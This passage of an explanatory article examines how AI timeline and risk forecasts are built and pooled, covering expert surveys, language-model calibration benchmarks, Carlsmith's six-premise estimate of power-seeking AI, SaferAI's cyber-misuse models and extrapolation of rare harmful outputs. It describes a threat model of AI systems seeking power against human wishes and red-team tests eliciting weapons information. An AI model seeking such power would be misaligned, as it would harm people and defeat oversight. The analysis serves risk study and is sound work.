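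The AI Futures Project argues that publishing such models is worthwhile because people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines and would otherwise rely on intuition alone. The episode partly supports this. Outsiders could find the error because the group had published its code, and they could not have checked an intuition in the same way. But the simulated range did not reflect the possibility that a correction could move the median by 27 months, since every run contained the same mistake. For the newer model, the group gave *d* a median of 0.92 and allowed it to vary, so the output includes more of the uncertainty about acceleration.

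## Asking people and language models for ranges

The AI Futures Project built its simulations on the beliefs of a few forecasters. Surveys collect such beliefs from hundreds or thousands of people, and researchers now put similar questions to language models. The ranges depend partly on the wording of the questions and on how analysts combine the answers.

### Years, probabilities or a full distribution

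In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents are given probabilities and answer with years. For example, they might estimate how many years it will take until there is a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a certain kind of AI exists. In the fixed-years format, they are given a number of years, such as 10 or 20, and estimate the probability that this AI will exist by then.

A survey can also ask for a full distribution, in which the respondent divides 100 percent among all possible outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such distributions for AI's impact by 2040, using a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8, 24 percent for level 9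 and 11 percent for level 10, which leaves 30 percent for lower levels.

The two fixed formats produce only a few points per person, so the analyst has to fit a curve through them. Suppose a respondent gives a 10 percent chance in 10 years and a 30 percent chance in 20. A log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) through both points reaches 50 percent after 32 years and 90 percent after 104. A Weibull curve through the same points reaches 50 percent after 29 years and 90 percent after 58. The respondent gave no probabilities beyond 20 years, so the upper end of the range depends heavily on the analyst's choice of curve.

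### Framing effects in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It randomly assigns each respondent one of the two fixed formats for the whole survey, according to its *FAQ* on the method. The two groups should therefore hold much the same beliefs on average, and any large difference between their answers comes from the format.

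There is such a difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that people who answer with probabilities for fixed years imply later dates than people who answer with years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years for the same definition of advanced AI. (Language models drafted most of that review, and RAND staff checked it.)

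Changing the definition has a much larger effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the years in which the combined answers reach a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
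| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every edition of the survey it is more than half a century later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the need for economic deployment in full automation, but this is doubtful because both questions ask when automation becomes feasible. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A range calculated from answers to only one of the questions leaves out the uncertainty that this gap reveals.

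AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at such venues. The answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. At the time, one of the strongest models available was OpenAI's o1, which had a 50 percent time horizon of 39 minutes.

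The survey's dates are also conditional on scientific work continuing without major disruption. Respondents who expect a war or a long regulatory pause to delay AI are supposed to ignore that possibility, so their unconditional forecasts would be later.

### The LEAP panel and its conditional median

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

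AI Impacts draws a new sample for each edition, while LEAP surveys the same people again, so it can show how stable their answers are. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level of impact experts expected from AI rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Some individual forecasts changed far more, but much of this movement cancelled out in the average. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than a whole level and 11 percent lowered it by as much.

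In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of its useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour.

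The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. For the date, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. It is tempting to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. For a single forecaster with these beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

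The same multiplication works for the other dates.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a conditional median of 2047, so a forecaster who gave both median answers would put the overall chance at 40 percent by 2047.

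These figures treat a panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which can be misleading. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50, 80 and 95 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 50, 20 and 90 percent chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' individual forecasts of AGI by 2050 are 25, 16 and 86 percent, with a median of 25 percent. To get the panel's median forecast for 2050, an analyst has to multiply each expert's answers before taking the median.

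The AGI question also asks about a future vote. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but think most colleagues won't accept that it has arrived until 2050. In an earlier question on three scenarios for 2030, the institute confused votes with probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the institute for reporting that experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Panelists had predicted the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Someone who is sure that 23 percent will choose it thinks a majority almost certainly won't. The institute later corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

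### Pooling two forecasters

An analyst who combines many answers into one range has to decide how to handle disagreement. For example, two forecasters, A and B, might each give an 80 percent range for the year an AI milestone arrives. A's range is 2030 to 2040 and B's is 2050 to 2060, and each forecaster's probabilities follow a bell curve centered on the middle year of the range.

The median of their medians, 2045, gives no range. It is also an odd summary of their views, because A is almost sure the milestone will have arrived by then and B is almost sure it won't have.

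Averaging quantiles means averaging the years that A and B give for the same probability. Their 10th percentiles, 2030 and 2050, average to 2040, and their 90th percentiles average to 2050. Averaging probabilities means averaging the chances that A and B give for arrival by a given year. A gives a 20 percent chance of arrival by about 2032 and B gives a chance close to zero, so the average is 10 percent.

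| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| B | 2050 | 2055 | 2060 |
| Averaged quantiles | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Averaged probabilities | 2032 | 2045 | 2058 |

Averaging quantiles gives a range as wide as the average of the two individual ranges, however much A and B disagree. If A and B are equally likely to be right, the averaged range, 2040 to 2050, contains the outcome only 10 percent of the time instead of 80. Averaging probabilities gives a range that contains it 80 percent of the time.

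The variance of the averaged distribution shows how much each kind of uncertainty contributes. It is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance between their central estimates. Each forecaster's standard deviation is 3.9 years, and each central estimate is 10 years from the common mean:

3.9² + 10² = 115

The combined standard deviation, the square root of the total variance, is 10.7 years. Disagreement among the forecasters accounts for 87 percent of that variance, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

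Averaging probabilities can also make a range too wide. If A and B had each made an independent random error in reading similar evidence, averaging their years would cancel part of the error, and the pooled range could be narrower than either of theirs. But A and B are 20 years apart, which would happen less than once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent and as small as their ranges imply. At least one of them is either overconfident or relying on different assumptions, so the wider range is the better choice.

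With more people, analysts often take the median of each quantile, which has much the same weakness as averaging quantiles. If the Forecasting Research Institute got the dates 2039 and 2065 this way, the 26 years between them describe a typical expert's uncertainty, and a range for the whole panel would need to be wider. The reverse mistake is to treat agreement as certainty. LEAP also asked for the longest 80 percent time horizon of any model by the end of 2026. The medians were similar, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, but they don't show how sure the forecasters in any group were.

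AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the probabilities, so its combined forecast includes disagreement among respondents. News reports usually mention only the year in which that forecast reaches 50 percent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by AI Impacts, recommends giving two points instead, such as a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. This is a clear improvement because it shows readers how uncertain the forecast is. The proposed short version, that experts think full automation is "most likely" between those years, is weaker because it leaves out the forecast's 40 percent chance of a date outside that range.

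The choice of average matters for single probabilities too. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. The difference comes from a minority with high estimates. Across three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more. Raising those people's answers from 25 to 90 percent would increase the mean but leave the median unchanged.

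### Language models as forecasters

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked general-purpose language models the same general question, using the wording of the 2023 survey. The models were available on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. Each model had to give a probability and a 90 percent interval for it. The researchers ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings and got 3,220 valid answers. The 10 percent in the title equals the median of the human researchers in 2024, but this is weak confirmation because models learn from overlapping collections of text, which may include reports of the earlier surveys. They therefore provide far less independent evidence than the same number of people.

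The intervals are also difficult to interpret. We can check a 90 percent interval for a city's population against the census figure, but nobody will ever observe the true probability of a catastrophe, so nobody can measure the coverage of intervals for it. Such an interval can at most express how much the model's estimate might change with more information or thought.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoided this problem by asking models for quantities that later became known. The benchmark has 1,000 questions based on news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and every model's documented training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, models could run unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles. They then gave a median and the lower and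 upper bounds of a 90 percent prediction interval.

None of the 11 models came close to covering 90 percent of the outcomes. The table lists eight of the models. Its last column estimates how much wider their intervals would have to be to reach 90 percent, assuming the models' errors follow a bell curve centred on their intervals.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
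| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 times |

With 1,000 independent questions, the 95 percent margin on each coverage figure is about 3 percentage points. That is far too small to explain the shortfall from 90 percent, but large enough that the order of the models ranked second to fifth could be due to chance. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

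Some questions may have been easier than real forecasting. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recalling or looking up a fact. But two of their three published examples are about the amount of climate finance that developed countries pledged in 2024 and the death toll of a plane crash in June 2025. A model could have found both in the news before September. If many questions are like these, coverage on open questions is lower than the figures in the table.

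All the models gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but they didn't widen them enough. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80, 90 and 95 percent intervals, coverage fell short each time, and by more at the higher levels. Most models' intervals contained over 80 percent of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of those above 100,000.

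The models' ranges also depended on how the researchers asked. When the question didn't state a confidence level, coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent for GPT-5.4's intervals and from 74 to 67 percent for Opus 4.6's. People rarely specify a level in ordinary use. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million but no probability that the true figure would fall within it.

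More reasoning helped some models. With background information but no search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65 percent at low reasoning effort to 73 percent at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76 and 78 percent. Search didn't help every model. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with the search tool than with background information alone.

### Agents forecasting their own success

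Before starting a task, an agent can also state the probability that it will succeed. An evaluator can then compare these probabilities with the share of runs that pass. QuantSightBench doesn't test this, because its questions are about events in the world. Agents may still be overconfident when they forecast their own work. Qin and Andriushchenko describe overconfidence as a recurring finding in earlier studies, in which language models often expressed high confidence in wrong answers.

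Such a forecast would be of little use if it were only calibrated. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, so a prediction of 50 percent for each would be right on average but wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. A useful forecast would have to give the first group a higher probability than the second before the agent starts.

An agent asked after the run has more information, but it may not recognise its own mistakes. In Li and Cai's experiments, Qwen3-8B repaired only 19 percent of its wrong steps. If it failed to notice most of the others, it would count them as correct when judging the result, and its estimate would be too high. The repair rate doesn't measure how often this happens, because an agent may notice an error and still be unable to fix it.

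An agent's overconfidence about single steps compounds over a multi-step plan. Suppose a plan works only if ten estimates all fall inside their 90 percent ranges, and the errors are independent. An agent that trusts its ranges would expect the plan to work 35 percent of the time. If the ranges cover only 75 percent of outcomes, as GPT-5.4's ranges do approximately, the plan works 6 percent of the time. If the errors were positively correlated, the plan would succeed more often, because the misses would tend to occur in the same runs.

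An agent can also be overconfident about a result even when it judges each step correctly, if it doesn't carry the uncertainty forward. Imagine that it estimates the number of users of a product, then the sales per user and finally the profit per sale, with a 90 percent range of a factor of 1.5 either way at each step. If it passes only its central estimate from one step to the next, it will give the final profit a range of a factor of 1.5. The correct factor for three independent errors is

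exp(√3 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.0

The narrower range would contain the true profit only 66 percent of the time, and only 54 percent after five such steps. In QuantSightBench, coverage fell from about 86 percent on questions where models did one round of search to 65 percent where they did five. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched longer on harder questions, and a further search doesn't have to build on an earlier estimate. To tell whether coverage falls because of dependent steps or harder questions, an evaluator would have to vary the number of dependent steps while keeping the difficulty of each step the same.

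## Risk estimates built from chains of steps and rare failures

No one can calculate the rate of AI catastrophes from past cases, because there have been none. Forecasters often split such a harm into steps that all have to happen, estimate a probability for each step, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A) × *P*(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given". The *p*<sup>*n*</sup> formula for an agent's steps is the special case in which every factor is equal and earlier steps make no difference. In a risk estimate, each factor is usually someone's judgment about a world in which all the earlier steps have already happened.

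### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this rule to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do.

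| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
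| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10 percent.

Modest changes to the factors can produce a shift of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

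### The multiple-stage fallacy

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or 1 in 64 overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. *The multiple stage fallacy* recounts how the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe three ways in which long chains of probabilities go wrong.

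One mistake is failing to make each stage's probability conditional on the earlier stages having happened. Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), thinks Silver probably judged the later stages using the beliefs he held at the start. He should have used the beliefs he would hold after seeing Trump pass the earlier stages.

Multiplying the initial estimates for each stage can greatly understate the chance of passing them all. Suppose a candidate is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 20 percent chance, and a forecaster finds both equally likely. The initial estimate for each stage is then 50 percent, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. But the real chance of passing all six is 13 percent, because each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong. After one success, the chance of passing the second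 stage is 68 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 64 percent chance of passing the last two.

People are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the market's price implied about an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. Both figures might have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 90 percent can't give a chain of 20 stages more than about 12 percent, however likely the outcome is.

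The remaining problem is that some of the listed stages may not be necessary. Carlsmith accepts this about his argument and calls his result a lower bound. For example, someone might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives his second premise describes.

The multiplication rule is still correct, and Carlsmith gives several arguments for using it despite these problems. Some outcomes do need many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the outcome directly may overlook how many. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better. Listing the premises lets critics see which one they disagree with, which they couldn't do from the 5 percent estimate alone.

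As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This is close to his six-premise estimate, which suggests that the number of premises had little effect. But the check is weak, because he made both sets of estimates and was by then used to thinking in six premises.

Forecasters who avoid long chains can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability. If ten independent routes each have a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 10 percent. A forecaster who finds 1 percent too extreme and gives each route 10 percent instead gets a total of about 65 percent.

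### Ranges that multiply

A forecaster who is unsure of the factors can give each one a range. Suppose there are six factors and the 95 percent range of each extends a factor of two either way. If the errors are independent, the range of the product extends a factor of exp(√6 × ln 2), or about 5.5. If all six errors move together, it extends a factor of 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64. For errors with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the factor is

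2<sup>√(6 + 30*ρ*)</sup>

The table also gives the mean of the product as a multiple of its median, assuming the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

| Correlation between errors | Factor either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 64 | 9.5 |

These factors suit small probabilities and quantities such as costs. A probability of 65 percent can't double, so the upper end of its range has to be closer to the estimate.

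Errors in the probabilities can remain correlated even when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises are conditional in this way, but someone who underestimates how hard it is to control advanced AI will probably set all three probabilities too low. Carlsmith found that drawing the premises' probabilities at random from ranges narrowed his overall range of 1 to 40 percent somewhat, but he warned that the draws missed some of these correlations.

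The mean risk exceeds the median because upward errors add more to the product than downward errors subtract from it. For example, if two independent factors are each equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, their product is 1 percent in a quarter of cases, 9 percent in half and 81 percent in the other quarter. The median is 9 percent and the mean is 25 percent, which is also the product of the two average factors (50 percent each). So replacing single numbers with independent ranges around the same averages doesn't lower the average risk. If both factors are always high or low together, the mean rises to 41 percent.

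### Bates's reanalysis

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, focuses on the gap between mean and median. Bates assigned probability ranges to the steps of an argument for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6 percent. He argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

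A risk that is probably below 3 percent can still have a much higher mean. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that we live in one where it is 50 percent. The median risk is 0.1 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the 5.1 percent estimate. The spread of estimates also matters, because research that showed where in that range the risk actually lies would be very valuable.

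Bates calculated the 1.6 percent by averaging the odds geometrically, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. For risks of 0.2 and 20 percent, the ordinary average is 10.1 percent, while the geometric average of the odds corresponds to 2.2 percent. In *Dissolving AI risk*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what could justify using such an average over possible worlds. Another replied that it is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, with several exceptions.

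The right average depends on what the two numbers represent. If they are two people's noisy estimates of the same risk, the geometric average is defensible. If they are the risks in two equally likely states of the world, the rules of probability require the arithmetic average, 10.1 percent. Bates refers to the world "we live in", which fits the second reading and makes the geometric average of 1.6 percent too low as the chance of a catastrophe.

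Readers also objected that Bates varied the numbers but kept the structure of the argument fixed. If he had put 80 percent weight on his chain and 20 percent on a different account that implied a 10 percent risk, the average would have been 3.3 percent instead of 1.6. A different structure could also lower the risk of the catastrophe the contest asked about, for instance if other kinds of harm came first.

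### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built chains that include quantities as well as probabilities. Most of the main contributors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and the general approach comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

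attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attempt

One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the best guesses are 10 groups of attackers, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage. The researchers divided an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives, and assumed that failure at any stage ends the attack. Experts estimated the chance of success at each stage, given success at the one before.

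The researchers represented AI assistance by making most of the factors depend on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. They then compared three levels of assistance: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025 (which solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench), and an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. They assumed that attackers can get around any safeguards.

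Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, made estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each factor and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five descriptions of imaginary experts. For comparison, they also had it make estimates for the ransomware scenario.

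A program then fitted a distribution to each answer, picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Using one expert per draw preserves some correlation between factors, because an expert who is pessimistic about one may be pessimistic about others. The table shows the result of 100,000 draws for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts and the best AI of October 2025.

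| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Recovery costs per year | $6.2 million | $77 million | $1.4 billion | 220 |
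| Total per year, with ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 200 |

Multiplying the most likely values in the first four rows gives about $30 million, well below the most likely product of $77 million. When distributions are skewed, the product of their most likely values usually isn't the most likely product, which is why the researchers sampled from the distributions. For the same reason, the $103 million in the last row can't be compared with the $102 million from best guesses without AI.

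The top of the range for yearly recovery costs is 220 times the bottom. The formula for independent errors gives a ratio of about 200 when applied to the four factors above, so drawing from one expert at a time introduced little correlation. If the four factors rose and fell together, the ratio would be about 29,000. The true correlation is unknown, but some is likely because an AI system that makes attacks succeed more often also makes them more profitable, which would attract more attackers.

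For an AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely total rises to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges mostly overlap. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which scenarios AI makes worse.

Comparing the estimates with and without AI can also mislead. Current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, current tools might get in an attacker's way. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the mean even if the central estimate stays the same. For example, with a median of $100 million and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, narrowing a 90 percent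 range from a factor of ten either way to a factor of three cuts the mean from $266 million to $125 million. Part of the apparent drop therefore probably comes from the shape of the ranges rather than from any effect of AI.

### What has been checked

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The ranges in the table leave out this disagreement because they come only from the simulated experts.

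The human experts' ranges may not be fully reliable either. An expert far from the group's average has reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that value.

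*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, which were results on Cybench, BountyBench and a third security benchmark, CyberGym. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the actual results and improved when the panels got more evidence. This is good evidence that language models can judge which security tasks are hard for AI. It doesn't show that their ranges are calibrated, because estimates that were always half the true value would still correlate perfectly with it.

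Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect benchmark scores to real attacks, and that a controlled study would be expensive and sometimes impossible. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on LessWrong, the modellers agree with a critic that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. Some of their experts had said that a benchmark task had little to do with the stage they were estimating. The modellers plan to add more realistic simulations and records of actual incidents.

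The starting values are also uncertain. Published figures for the mean ransom payment ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, partly because they covered different years and different samples of companies. In a rough check, scaling the model's ransom income up to all attackers of this kind gave about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But this tests only the ransom part of the model without AI. The models also leave out how defenders might respond and don't treat rare, extremely costly attacks separately.

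The critic suspected that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than the chain. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this for a different danger, asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Direct questions avoid multiplying errors, but they don't show which step the experts disagree about. Outcomes won't soon show whether the estimates are accurate either, because ten years without such an epidemic would be 97 percent likely at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher one.

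### No failures in a thousand runs

For some of the factors in a chain, a developer can run tests, but the failures that matter most may be too rare to show up. Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out at the 95 percent level:

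*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent. The true rate could be zero, but a rate of 0.3 percent would produce about 300 failures in 100,000 uses. In general, the bound after *n* clean runs is close to 3/*n*, so showing at this confidence level that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 clean runs.

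The calculation requires independent runs and a reliable way of detecting failures. If the 1,000 runs are ten repetitions of 100 prompts, and repetitions of a prompt always end the same way, there are only 100 independent observations and the bound is 3 percent. If the scoring program misses half of all failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 percent even with no recorded failures in 1,000 independent runs.

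A Bayesian analyst can get a full distribution for the failure rate from the same data, but the result depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst initially assumes that all failure rates are equally likely, 1,000 clean runs imply an average rate of 0.1 percent and a 99 percent chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000 uses. An analyst with strong prior reasons to expect a tiny rate would get much lower estimates.

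### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A pass-or-fail record of 1,000 clean runs does not show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output varies by chance, so a question it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. For each test question, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. They can often calculate very small values directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

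The most dangerous question among 100,000 is likely to be worse than the most dangerous one among 1,000. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one question in *n*, they assume that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *K* *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>

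They estimate the constants *K* and *a* by fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten test questions with the highest probabilities.

Suppose *Q* is one in a million for 100 questions and one in 10,000 for 1,000 questions. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these are −6 and −4, so a tenfold increase in questions shrinks the distance from zero by a third. If this pattern continues, the distance is 2.7 at 10,000 questions, a probability of 0.2 percent, and 1.8 at 100,000 questions, a probability of 1.7 percent. The forecast rises steeply even if no response in the original test was harmful.

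Harm can also be likely when no single question is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. The researchers call this chance the aggregate risk and calculate it from the same fitted curve.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Most of the tests asked whether Anthropic models would reveal how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these questions and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a simpler alternative, they fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test questions instead of using only the highest ones. The table gives the average error as a factor, converted from the logarithmic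 errors they report.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
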